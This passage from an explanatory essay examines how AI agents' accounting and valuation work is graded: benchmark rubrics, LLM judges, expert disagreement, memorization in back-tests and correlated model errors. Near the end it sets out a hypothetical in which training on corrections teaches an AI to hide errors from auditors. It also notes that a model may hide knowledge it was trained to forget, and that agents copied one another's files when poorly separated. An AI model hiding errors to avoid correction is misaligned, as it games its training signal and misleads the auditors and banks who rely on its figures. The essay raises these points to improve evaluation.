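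The researchers say that a figure inside the range is defensible because professionals demonstrably use it, though they accept that this is weaker than being correct. Grading against a range is also fairer than grading against one analyst's figure, since it doesn't penalise an agent for a difference that is common among professionals. Other items test the reasoning. About 600 unpublished workbooks are available for future tasks, so a developer can't simply train on the answers.

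This is a good case for using the range to detect extreme figures, much as an auditor uses a range around an estimate. It is a weaker case for giving full marks to any figure inside the range. If discount rates range from 7% to 11% and growth is 2%, an asset that will pay 100 next year could be worth 2,000 at the lowest rate or 1,111 at the highest, and either rate would earn 2. GAUGE could treat a figure inside the range as merely acceptable and leave the top mark to a judge who reads the reasons for the figure. The judge could also give credit for a well-argued figure outside the range.

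It is also unclear whose practice the ranges should describe. Ben-David and Chinco (2024), in *Expected EPS × Trailing P/E*, read 513 analyst reports and found that most analysts valued a company by multiplying its expected earnings by a past price-to-earnings ratio instead of using a discount rate. GAUGE takes its discount rates from workbooks that include one, so these rates may describe how analysts fill in a DCF model better than how they usually value a share.

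### Forecasts that nobody has checked yet

The GAUGE score doesn't depend on what happened to the companies. The judge rewards a memo for making three to five claims that could prove false, but the benchmark doesn't check whether they do. *ValueBlindBench* (Chang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) describes the same difficulty with AI-written investment arguments, which people need to evaluate before they can see the returns. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026) grades AI-written research reports partly on the accuracy of their forecasts and valuations.

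GAUGE could add such a test with little extra work, because the researchers kept the agents' workbooks. One task asks for a valuation of the consulting firm Accenture as of 30 April 2026, with forecasts for 2026 to 2030. Once companies publish their 2026 results, anyone with the workbooks can compare the agents' forecasts of revenue and profit margins with the actual figures. They can do the same for the forecasts of the human participants and the original professional models. One year's results would still be limited evidence, since the 48 companies operate in much the same economy. Share prices would be a much noisier test than revenue.

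The GAUGE scores date from July 2026, and nobody appears to have published results for later models. The closest substitute is Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026), in which agents build financial models from supplied data. On 20 October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 led with 76.7%, compared with 73.7% for Claude Fable 5. GPT-6 Astra scored 71.7%, slightly below the older GPT-5.6 Sol at 72.3%. On DCF models alone, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 70% and Claude Fable 5 scored 69%. On this evidence, newer AI models had improved only a little at this kind of work by October.

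Vals AI grades each workbook against one expert's model, so its percentages are not comparable with GAUGE scores. When Claude Fable 5.1 built models from scratch, it passed 89% of the checks on formulas but only 64% of those on numbers. Vals AI explains that a formula can point to the right cells and still give the wrong result if one of those cells is wrong. Some of the failed numbers may also be reasonable choices that differ from the expert's. There is less room for such disagreement than in GAUGE, because the tasks supply many of the inputs. Grading a second expert's workbook against the first expert's would show how much of the 36% failure rate is error.

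## AI accounting and finance work graded by expert rubrics

Routine accounting suits a rubric, a written list of criteria that a grader checks one by one. Bookkeepers who reconcile the same bank account should get the same answer, unlike professionals who value the same company, who often disagree. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) used rubrics to test how well AI agents close a company's books at the end of a month. The benchmark comes from Mercor, a company that hires professionals to help train and test AI, and Ramp, which makes software for finance departments. Forty-two accounting experts, with a median of 11 years' experience, designed ten fictional companies with 16 tasks each.

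### One reconciliation and its 24 criteria

Mercor also published ten tasks from an eleventh company, a small law firm in Philadelphia. One task concerns costs that the firm pays on a client's behalf. The firm should record "hard" costs, such as court fees that the client will repay, as assets and "soft" costs, such as photocopying, as expenses. The agent has to compare the ledger of these costs with the firm's main accounts and find any costs in the wrong category. The instructions don't say which of the firm's 90 files to open.

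The experts planted an error. The firm had recorded $23,500 of fees for outside lawyers on a case called Whitfield as an expense, although a document in the files authorised it to recover them. The rubric's 24 criteria include these five:

- The ledger balance is $0.00.
- The balance in the main accounts is $0.00.
- The difference between the two is $0.00.
- The firm should have recorded the Whitfield fees as an asset.
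- The Whitfield fees total $23,500.00.

Each of the 24 criteria is either met or not met, and all count equally. Muse Spark 1.1, a model from Meta, met 11 (45.8%). It confirmed that both balances were zero and found three mislabelled costs worth $2,950. But it concluded from the matching zeros that nothing was missing, and it never opened the document about recovering the Whitfield fees. A supervisor would probably call this a failed reconciliation, but it gets nearly half marks because the criteria are weighted equally.

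Grading an answer against small, separate criteria can also penalize trivial omissions. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* shows an answer that earned credit for reporting both balances as zero but lost a mark for not stating the difference between them.

### Reviewing the rubric and choosing the judge

The expert who writes a task also writes a model answer that meets every criterion. Each criterion must cover one fact or judgment, make sense on its own and concern only the final answer. Another expert then reviews the task, and software checks it for faults.

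As a last check, independent experts solved 20 of the tasks from scratch. Their answers matched the official ones on 273 of 276 criteria (99%), and the three differences were all in one task. By comparison, professional valuation models of the same company typically matched on about a third of their figures. This is good evidence that most of the tasks have one right answer, but with one faulty task in 20, the true share of faulty tasks could plausibly be as high as 25%.

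The LLM judge, DeepSeek v4-Flash, receives the task, one criterion and the agent's final answer. To test it, three experts marked 1,687 criteria. Pairs of experts agreed 92.8% of the time, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters) of 0.857. The LLM judge matched the experts' majority verdict on 97.1% of the criteria.

An inexpensive model can do this because the criterion usually contains the answer. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had financial professionals write 160 questions and grade language models' replies. When GPT-4o chose between a right and a wrong reply, it agreed well with the experts on questions it could answer itself, with a kappa of 0.86. On questions it couldn't answer, kappa fell to 0.16 when it used its own answer as the key. Giving judges an expert's answer largely solved the problem.

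The judge doesn't see how the agent reached its answer, so a lucky guess earns full credit. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a design task in which GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was malformed. The Center had built an LLM judge that opened the files, but still concluded that human judges were necessary.

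### The results from July and November

Benchek and colleagues ran nine models eight times on each of the 160 tasks. Their main score is the average share of criteria met over three of those runs. The table shows the top four models and the lowest:

| Model, July 2026 | Criteria met | Tasks fully solved on one try | Solved at least once in eight | Solved all eight times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.4% | 9.5% | 20.1% | 1.9% |
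| Muse Spark 1.1 | 52.6% | 7.7% | 21.5% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.5% | 8.4% | 17.9% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.0% | 4.1% | 13.7% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 24.4% | 0.2% | 1.9% | 0.0% |

No model fully solved more than 2.6% of the tasks on all eight tries, and 58% of the tasks were never solved by any model. A company that closes its books every month needs such consistency. But the last column also depends on the judge, which rejected 2.6% of the criteria that the experts considered met. If those errors were independent, a perfect answer to a task with ten criteria, the median, would get full marks 0.974¹⁰ = 77% of the time, and eight perfect answers would all get full marks only 0.974⁸⁰ = 12% of the time. The judge probably makes fewer errors on clear answers and repeats the same ones, so a perfect agent should score above 12% but would be unlikely to reach 100%.

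The judge's errors seem to affect some models more than others, although Benchek and colleagues say they affect all models equally. In their data, the experts disagreed with 8.2% of the judge's decisions to credit GPT-5.6 Sol with meeting a criterion, compared with 1.6% for Claude Fable 5. Correcting for both wrongly given and wrongly withheld credit would lower GPT-5.6 Sol's score by about 2.5 points, to roughly 49%, close to Claude Opus 4.8's score. This estimate is based on only 40 of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers.

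Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* reports a score of 56.4% on tasks chosen for their difficulty. The researchers started with 599 tasks on which leading models did well, then kept the companies on whose tasks three of those models scored lowest. The score is therefore weak evidence of how much ordinary bookkeeping a model can do, and it doesn't support Mercor's description of the best models as completing just over half of the work a professional would. Claude Opus 4.8 was one of the three models used to choose the tasks, which may have lowered its score compared with Muse Spark 1.1.

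Scores also depend on how much the tester spends. With a limit of $1 per task, Claude Fable 5 met 11.8% of the criteria and Muse Spark 1.1 met 47.2%. With a limit of $50, Claude Fable 5 led by less than 4 points but cost about $32 per run, compared with $5 for Muse Spark 1.1.

By late November 2026, the top score on Mercor's leaderboard was 71.5%. That leaderboard has 100 tasks instead of 160 and averages four runs instead of three, so the rise from 56.4% doesn't measure progress. If Mercor had simply dropped 60 of the original tasks, and Claude Fable 5 had averaged 31% on those, the model's July score on the remaining 100 would have been 71.5%. Newer models have probably improved as well, but measuring by how much would require running the old and new models on the same tasks.

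### One right answer or a judgment

Each kind of task in the benchmark could contain both sorts of criteria. Most of the tasks are private, so the examples here are only illustrations:

| Kind of task | Number in July | One right answer | Needs judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconciliation | 61 | The difference between two balances | Whether a small unexplained difference is worth pursuing |
| Data entry | 26 | The amount on an invoice | Which account best fits an unusual purchase |
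| Variance analysis | 28 | How far spending exceeded the budget | Which causes deserve the manager's attention |
| Schedules and accruals | 45 | How much of a prepaid insurance policy is left | How much of what clients owe will never be paid |

The experts wanted every task to have a single defensible answer, and they allowed a range around a number only for rounding. They can turn a judgment into a calculation by putting a policy in the files, such as reserving 10% of invoices more than 90 days overdue. Getting such a task right shows that an agent can follow a reserve policy, but not that it would choose a good one.

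Benchek and colleagues also removed 24 tasks in which the right response was to refuse or ask for more information. They acknowledge that accountants constantly must decide whether to ask a question or proceed on an assumption. The benchmark therefore tests very little of what makes an insurance reserve or a loan allowance difficult to estimate.

Claude Fable 5 met 59.4% of the criteria in reconciliation but only 51.0% in schedules and accruals. Benchek and colleagues attribute the low scores in schedules and accruals to multi-step work that relies heavily on judgment. If each task has one right answer, long calculations may explain them better. But some mistakes were failures to read evidence critically. In one task, Claude Fable 5 treated a report by a charity's programme director as written permission from a donor, and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted.

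### When hedging should cost marks

The judge on Mercor's leaderboard penalizes "scattergunning", or hedging across several answers. This makes sense for the Whitfield fees. If an agent wrote "$2,950, $21,000 or $23,500", its answer would include the right figure, but the accountant would still have to work out which one it was. Without a penalty, an agent could raise its score by listing every number in the file.

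The same rule could penalize the better answer when agents estimate a reserve against unpaid bills. Suppose one agent writes "$50,000" and another writes "Record $50,000, but anything from $35,000 to $70,000 is defensible, depending on whether the largest client pays." The second agent commits to the same figure and also explains how uncertain it is, as accounting rules often require companies to do. A judge looking for several answers might mark the second answer down because it includes a range.

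The penalty probably does little harm in this benchmark, where nearly every question has one answer. It would do more harm if a developer trained a model to score well under this rule and a company then used the model to set reserves. A rubric for estimates could require a single figure for the accounts and grade the stated range separately, giving no credit for a range too wide to be useful.

### PRBench's finance questions

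In *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) graded answers to more open questions, such as how to structure a cross-border acquisition or whether to concentrate an investment portfolio. The benchmark has 600 finance tasks and 500 legal ones. The people who wrote the finance tasks needed a master's degree, six years' experience or the CFA qualification for investment professionals.

Each rubric has 10 to 30 criteria with weights from −10 to 10, and those with negative weights describe faults. Suppose the positive criteria are worth 10, 6 and 4 points, and citing an irrelevant tax rule has a weight of −8. An answer that meets the first and third criteria but cites the rule scores (10 + 4 − 8)/20, or 30%. Because the criteria are weighted, missing the central error in a task like the Whitfield reconciliation could lower the score much more than missing a balance. "Handling Uncertainty"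 is one of the categories, so an answer can earn points for explaining what it depends on.

An independent expert reviewed each finished rubric and marked every criterion as agree or disagree, with an agreement rate of 93.9%. In a separate test on 101 tasks, two experts graded the same answers and often differed on whether an answer met a criterion (kappa 0.589). The LLM judge used for the main results, o4-mini, agreed with the two experts about as much as they agreed with each other, with an average kappa of 0.603.

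The 93.9% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reviewers saw the criteria before giving an opinion. A reviewer may accept "mentions currency risk" as reasonable without having thought of it as important. To find out how much a rubric depends on its author, researchers could have two experts separately write rubrics for the same question, then check whether both rank the answers in the same order.

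The best model scored 0.51 on the finance tasks and 0.39 on the hardest half. These scores are out of date because the models are from 2025, but the evidence on how well experts agree is still current.

### When experts disagree about almost every answer

Agreement was much lower in *Evaluating Large Language Models (LLMs) in Financial NLP* (Mohsin, 2025). Five language models answered ten questions about each of 21 annual reports from large technology companies. Some questions called for an opinion, such as which business strategy suits the company best. Five expert raters marked all 1,050 answers from 1 to 5 for relevance, completeness, clarity, conciseness and factual accuracy.

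Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between graders, ranged from −0.071 to 0.125. A value of 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Even on factual accuracy, alpha never exceeded 0.101. The five models' average marks ranged from 3.92 to 4.08, a gap too small to justify choosing one model over another when graders agreed so little about individual answers.

Alpha may be low partly because most of the answers deserved about a 4. It drops when cases are alike, as it did for the appraisers with three similar buildings. Mohsin also calculated alpha separately for each model, which leaves out differences between models. On conciseness, all five raters gave Gemini the lowest average mark and put DeepSeek first or joint first. Raters who can't agree on single answers may therefore still agree about a large, consistent difference between two systems.

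### Several defensible ratings

Researchers often discard replies on which experts disagree. Krumdick and colleagues excluded the 14% of replies on which their experts reached no consensus or were mostly unsure. This is reasonable in a study of factual correctness, but in a study of loan allowances it would remove many of the cases that matter most.

In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) analyse another problem caused by taking a majority vote. Graders usually have to pick one rating even when they think two are reasonable. People and language models may break such ties differently, so a test of their agreement partly measures how they break ties.

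Suppose ten accountants decide whether a memo adequately explains a loan allowance. All ten think that both "yes" and "no" are defensible, but when they have to choose, seven cautiously say no. The majority vote makes "no" the correct answer. Two LLM judges then rate the same memo:

| | Forced choice | Answers considered defensible | Error under the new measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten accountants | 7 no, 3 yes | Yes and no | |
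| Judge A | Yes | Yes and no | 0 |
| Judge B | No | No only | 0.5 |

The usual test marks judge A wrong and judge B right, even though A views the memo as the accountants do. Guerdan and colleagues instead ask each rater for a "response set", meaning all the ratings they consider reasonable. The error is the average squared difference between the judge's and the raters' values across the possible answers. All the accountants accept both "yes" and "no", so their values are 1 and 1. Judge B's values are 0 and 1, so its error is ((1 − 0)² + (1 − 1)²)/2 = 0.5.

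They also check whether using an LLM judge instead of accountants would change decisions. For example, a firm might send a memo back whenever at least half of its accountants would consider "no" defensible. Decision consistency is the share of memos for which the LLM judge and the accountants would lead the firm to the same action.

The later version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, tested nine commercial language models on 11 rating tasks. Judges chosen by the usual method performed up to 31% worse than those chosen using response sets. The first version tested only whether online comments were toxic, so the gain from response sets could be smaller or larger in financial work.

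Response sets also work only if raters are selective. If the accountants accept both answers for every memo to avoid an argument, a judge that never distinguishes good memos from bad ones will get a perfect score.

### Ranking answers instead of scoring them

In *LegalBench2*, Guha handles disagreement among lawyers differently. Several expert attorneys compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer, so quality is judged as better or worse. Response sets record which ratings are acceptable, while preferences can show which of two acceptable answers is better. But a ranking alone doesn't show whether the preferred answer is good enough to use.

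Combining several experts' preferences can also fail to produce a ranking. Suppose one expert ranks three memos A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. A majority then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Guha proposes a separate leaderboard for each attorney, which would keep such differences visible. A bank could do the same for credit officers who weigh growth and safety differently.

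*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared preferences with rubrics. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality, and practising attorneys from a single pool provided about 1,500 rubric scores and 1,500 preferences. Averaged across tasks, the rank correlation with the intended order of quality was 0.908 for preferences and 0.150 for rubrics. The preferences also took less than half the time.

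The difference was smaller for single judgments. Preferences identified the intended winner 66.9% of the time and rubrics 54.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers created the quality levels by giving the model different instructions, so part of the result may reflect how easily attorneys notice polish. Preferences also don't show an accountant which figure is wrong. A rubric seems better for catching the $23,500 error, and a comparison seems better for judging two explanations of a loan allowance, though nobody appears to have run this experiment on accounting work.

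### Grading by hand

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, graded models on tasks its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to meet the standards Epoch expects of human work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In October 2026 the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported a second round in November. None of the six models met the standard for an employee on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two had roughly tied on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. In research tasks, the models tended to settle for their first attempt and struggled to pick out the most important findings. A colleague can notice these faults more easily than a rubric author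 can list them in advance. However, the standard comes from one small organisation, so accounting firms would need to repeat the exercise with their own work.

The models also rated their own output above better human work, so LLM judges may be unreliable for comparing the two. Benchek and colleagues tested for this bias by having DeepSeek v4-Flash do the accounting tasks and then grade its own answers. It scored 37.1%, well below the leaders, which they took as a sign that it wasn't inflating its own score. But a weak model that added 5 points to its own score would also finish below the leaders. To rule this out, they would need a second judge to grade the same answers.

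### The case for blind grading

People can be biased in the other direction. Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Man Versus Machine*, gave auditors evidence that contradicted management's figure for a complex estimate. Some auditors learned that the evidence came from their firm's AI system, and others that it came from a human specialist. Those who thought it came from AI proposed smaller corrections, especially when management's inputs were relatively objective.

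The auditors may have had sensible reasons to trust the AI less, particularly with the systems of that time. An auditor deciding how far to rely on evidence should consider how reliable its source has been. But a grader is judging a finished memo, which is equally good whoever wrote it. If graders know which memos came from AI, their marks will reflect their opinion of AI as well as the quality of the work.

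Researchers can measure the effect of an AI label by giving the same memo to 40 auditors and telling half of them, chosen at random, that AI wrote it. (They should explain the deception afterwards.) If the average mark is 70 without the label and 64 with it, the label lowered the mark by 6 points. If graders knew who wrote what, an AI system whose work was 3 points better than an analyst's would then score 3 points lower.

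To avoid this, a tester can mix human and AI answers, put them all in the same format and remove the names. Graders will still recognize some answers by their length or phrasing, so the tester should also ask them to guess who wrote each one. If half the answers are human and graders guess right about half the time, the blinding worked. If they guess right 90% of the time, their marks may still reflect what they think of AI.

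## Which grading methods carry over to AI recommendations

Blind grading keeps graders' opinions of AI out of the marks, but a tester still has to decide what to compare the AI's figure with. The existing methods differ in how long they take, who controls them and how they fail:

| What is judged | Compared with | Delay | Who controls the grader | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance reserves | Later claim payments | Ten years or more | The insurer, which pays or disputes claims | The insurer can influence the payments |
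| Internal controls, premiums, ESG ratings | Other professionals' judgments | Days | Whoever picks the panel | Experts can share a mistake |
| Company accounts | Restatements | Months to years | The company, its auditor and the regulator | Many errors never come to light |
| Corporate credit ratings | Defaults | One to ten years | The agency, which decides what counts as a default | Too few defaults to test the top grades |
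| AAA ratings of pooled debt | A second agency's rating, then downgrades | None, then several years | The agencies | Both agencies adjusted towards the same answer |
| Buildings and homes | Sale prices | Months | Buyers and sellers | The valuer may have seen the price |
| Whole companies | A judge's figure or a later share sale | Often years | Courts and investors | No truer figure exists to check the judge |
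| AI-built valuation models | Professionals' usual range, code checks, an LLM judge | Hours | The benchmark's developers | A typical figure earns full marks without good reasons |
| AI bookkeeping | Expert rubrics | Hours | The expert who writes the rubric | Works poorly where several answers are defensible |

The quick grading methods mostly rely on somebody's opinion of the right answer. The slow ones rely on opinion less, but people with a stake in the result often have some control over them, as insurers do over claim payments. An AI developer has similar control when it picks the test for its own model.

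### Outcomes that arrive too late

Defaults are equally good evidence for grading a person's predictions or an AI's, but AI models change faster than their default predictions can be graded. Lu and colleagues published their test of Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, and by November Epoch AI was testing Claude Fable 5.2. A bank that saved the older model's one-year default predictions in July 2026 could not finish grading them until July 2027.

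The old version's record is still some evidence about the new one if the two tend to give the same answers. The bank can check this by running both on the same files. If they agree on 95 loans out of 100, most of the record carries over. The record doesn't help with the other five, where the new version may be better or worse.

Testing a model on past cases, or back-testing, avoids the wait, but a language model may already have read how those cases turned out.

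### Memorized outcomes

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, asked GPT-4o for past economic figures, giving it only each figure's name and date. The model's training data ended in October 2023. For earlier dates, its answers were off by an average of 0.03 percentage points for the US unemployment rate and 0.15 points for economic growth. For later dates, the average errors were 0.26 and 0.95 points.

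They then told the model to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether each quarter's growth was above 2.5%. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0% for later ones, so the instruction made no visible difference. For quarters after the real cutoff, it was right 40% of the time. That figure probably comes from only about five quarters, so it is weak evidence of how well GPT-4o forecasts.

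Hiding names didn't work reliably either. Lopez-Lira and colleagues replaced the names, numbers, places and dates in earnings call transcripts with placeholders. GPT-4o still identified the company in every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft. It also identified the company, quarter and year of a call by the furniture company Ethan Allen. A small borrower would be harder to recognise, but the model might still work out the year from general business conditions.

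Bad back-test results are as hard to interpret as good ones. A correct answer may come from skill or from recall of the training data, while a wrong one may be a genuine forecast or an imitation of what a forecaster would have written at the time. Lopez-Lira and colleagues conclude that testing a model on dates before its training cutoff can't measure forecasting skill at all.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, tried to estimate how much memory contributes to a model's forecasts. They gave Llama-3.3-70B a company's name and a date and asked whether the share price went up or down, with "unknown" as a third option. The recall score is the total probability the model puts on "up" and "down". In July 2020, Kodak's shares rose by as much as 318% in a day after news of a government loan. Given only the company and the date, the model put a probability of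 about 99.99% on "up". Average recall scores fell almost to zero for dates after the model's training data ended in December 2023.

The researchers then had the model read headlines and predict the next day's share returns. Before the cutoff, a one-step improvement in its verdict, such as from neutral to positive, was associated with a return 0.21 percentage points higher. This link was about 32% stronger when the recall score was one standard deviation above average, compared with about 12% in a similar test on companies' capital spending. The extra strength disappeared for headlines from 2024, as expected if memory caused it. But recall scores were close to zero that year, so there was little variation to test.

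The surest way to test AI on old cases is to use a model that has never read about the outcomes. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) describes a separate model for each year from 2013 to 2024, trained only on text available by then. Investment portfolios built with these models did almost as well as portfolios built with models that had read later text. In a test of trading on news, *DatedGPT* (2026) reports an average return of 0.283% for a model that had read nothing from the year in question and 0.330% for a version that had. These models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones (up to 4 billion parameters in the first study), so the results may not apply to the AI system a bank would buy.

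Another approach is to correct an ordinary model's answers for memorization. In *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026), such a correction lowered average back-test returns for four of five models. The drop is consistent with memorization having inflated the returns, but the correction could also have removed some real skill.

*Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) keeps the answers out of the training data by asking models for economic figures before their official release. A bank can do the same with new loans if it is willing to wait for the outcomes. It can also test models on its private records of past loans, which are unlikely to be in the training data. However, a model tested on loans from 2007 has been trained on text about the financial crisis, and may predict heavy losses for that reason alone.

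### Advice that changes the outcome

A bank that acts on an AI's recommendations also changes the evidence it can use to grade them. If the AI helps decide who gets a loan, the selective-outcomes problem carries over from one version to the next, because the bank will test the new version mostly on applicants approved with the old version's help.

A bank can also prevent the outcome that the AI predicted. Suppose the AI gives each of 200 borrowers a 20% chance of default, and the bank responds by demanding more collateral from half of them, chosen at random. Of the 100 borrowers left alone, 20 default, compared with 10 of the 100 who provided collateral. The overall default rate is 15%, which makes the AI look too pessimistic, although it was right about what would happen if the bank did nothing. Because the bank chose at random, it can check the AI's prediction against the borrowers it left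 alone and measure the effect of the collateral by comparing the two groups. If loan officers had picked the 100 borrowers they were most worried about, the comparison would mix the effect of the collateral with the officers' judgment.

Researchers can try to fill in refused applicants' missing outcomes by extrapolating from accepted applicants, as in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021). Like reweighting, this can fail if loan officers knew something that isn't in the records. For such cases, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) generally produces a range of possible results instead of a single figure.

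*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) suggests using expert agreement to fill in some of the missing outcomes. In lending, a tester might record a default for any applicant whom nearly every loan officer would refuse. This helps if the officers are right, but if they share a prejudice about some kind of borrower, the tester would mark the AI wrong for disagreeing with them.

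### Copies are not independent experts

A bank that wants ten opinions can run one AI system ten times, or ask ten different systems. Whether the average is better than a single opinion depends on how closely their errors are related:

spread of the average = spread of one judge × √((1 + (n − 1) × correlation) / n)

If each judge's errors have a standard deviation of 10, the error of a ten-judge average has a standard deviation of 3.2 when the judges' errors are independent, 5.3 when the correlation between them is 0.2, and 9.5 when it is 0.9. At a correlation of 0.9, averaging ten judges is barely more precise than using one.

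Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this correlation for language models that chose the better of two answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, did the same for models that judged how two sentences are logically related, such as whether one follows from the other. The last column shows how many independent judges would give an average with the same spread.

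| Panel | Average correlation of errors | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Five small models, each prompted in two ways | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six leading models and five small ones | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| Kohli's nine models from seven companies | 0.39 | 2.2 |

Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as models from the same company. Mixing strong and weak models gave more independent evidence, but a majority vote of the three leading models was still more accurate, at 93.3% compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel.

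In Kohli's main test, the nine models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single model at 71.8%. A majority vote of independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

Other studies find that models often make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), two wrong models picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best model's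 90.5%.

These questions all had an accepted answer. The closest evidence on open-ended judgment comes from Kim and colleagues, who had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions. The models' differences from a human's ratings correlated with one another at about 0.65. Some of this correlation comes from the human ratings, because an unusually harsh one makes every model look too generous.

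AI models' answers can also differ widely in finance. Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, had seven models from different companies score managers' answers in 1,946 earnings calls on 13 measures. The average rank correlation between two models was 0.52. It was 0.85 for how positive the text was, but 0.23 for a measure that only required counting specific words, such as names and dates, and dividing by the length of the text.

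About a third of the variation in scores came from differences between calls that showed up in all the models' scores. Another third came from some models scoring consistently higher than others, and the rest came from models scoring particular calls differently. Averaging the seven models' scores gave reliable rankings for ten of the 13 measures but reliable levels for only five. A loan-loss allowance is a level, so averaging several AI systems may help a bank rank its loans but not decide how much money to set aside. The models were inexpensive ones from late 2025. Newer, stronger models disagreed less, but a substantial gap remained.

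Disagreement between models may not show which cases are difficult. Boustanifar and Mansouri found no significant link between the models' disagreement about a call and analysts' later disagreement about the company. The models' stated confidence didn't identify the more dependable scores either.

Copies of one model aren't independent just because their answers vary. In *Machine Spirits* (2026), AI traders running the same model made varied price predictions in a simulated market, but they also shared an error that averaging their predictions would not remove. If copies see one another's work, their agreement is even weaker evidence that they are right. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026), 150 AI agents separately analysed the same stock market data. Written reviews by other AI agents barely changed the spread of their results, but seeing the five top-rated reports reduced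 it sharply, largely because the agents imitated those reports. In trial runs without proper separation, agents found and copied one another's files.

### Training on corrections

Restatements and inspection findings are tempting training data because someone has already labelled the mistakes. But if a developer trains an AI to produce figures that nobody corrects, it could learn to make errors that are hard to find. Suppose it can set allowances in two ways:

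| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Allowances with a material error | 4% | 8% |
| Share of those errors that someone finds | 50% | 10% |
| Allowances corrected later | 2% | 0.8% |

Training that penalises corrections would favour method B, which makes twice as many errors. This could happen without anyone intending it, because method B might put the most doubtful assumption in a part of the calculation that auditors rarely check.

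No published experiment appears to have tested this argument on accounting figures. The nearest result is a proof by Lopez-Lira and colleagues that when a model is trained to forget events after a certain date, its answers alone can't reveal whether it has forgotten them or learned to hide them. Similarly, either better figures or less visible errors could cause a drop in corrections.

The distinction between an error and bad luck is still useful for grading AI. A reviewer can open a random sample of the AI's files, including those nobody has questioned, and check whether the AI ignored information it had. The developer shouldn't train on that sample, or the next version may learn what the reviewers look for.

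### Repeating and altering a case

Ashton waited at least six weeks before giving auditors the same cases again. A tester can start a language model afresh each time and run the same case 50 times in a day without earlier answers affecting later ones.

In *Assessing Consistency and Reproducibility in the Outputs of Large Language Models*, Wang and Wang (2025) ran three OpenAI models 50 times on several finance tasks. When two of the models were asked whether a sentence was about the future, they gave the same answer all 50 times for over 92% of the sentences. Numerical earnings predictions varied much more, especially with the weaker models. Combining three to five runs removed most of the inconsistency. Alex Kim reports in an undated abstract that measures from a single run can produce unstable and falsely significant results in financial research.

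More recent models can also be inconsistent. In *LLM Output Drift* (2025), small models gave identical answers to financial tasks every time on the setting meant to remove randomness, but a 120-billion-parameter model did so only 12.5% of the time. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) describes five runs of Claude Opus 5.5 on one document on the same day. Two runs reached opposite conclusions about whether a study met a requirement, and the other three were inconclusive.

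Consistent answers can still be wrong. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) describes answers that stay the same when the tester reorders or relabels the options but are wrong each time. Wang and Wang's models repeated their own answers at least 96.8% of the time on sentences on which human experts disagreed. A bank that saw only the repeated answers would not know that those cases were debatable.

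A stricter test is to change a detail that shouldn't matter and measure how much the recommendation changes. The tester can change the borrower's name, reverse the order of the documents or add a figure that management would like to see. Testing people this way requires separate groups, because anyone who saw both versions would notice the change.

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) reports a related test of a credit-risk system. Changes of about 1% in the inputs moved the predicted chance of default by nearly 8 percentage points on average, and in one case by 33 points. The inputs came from borrowers' own statements, so a borrower who rounded a figure could get a very different result. The system's stated probabilities also failed the researchers' calibration test.

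An AI system can record every assumption it uses, and Griffin and Tang's study of pooled debt shows the value of such a record. In Gao and Xiao's experiment with 150 agents, the middle half of the estimates of yearly growth in trading volume spanned 10.7 percentage points. Nearly all of this spread came from whether an agent measured volume in dollars or shares. Among agents that made the same choice, the range was at most 0.25 points. Without a record of that choice, the agents would have seemed to disagree about the market.

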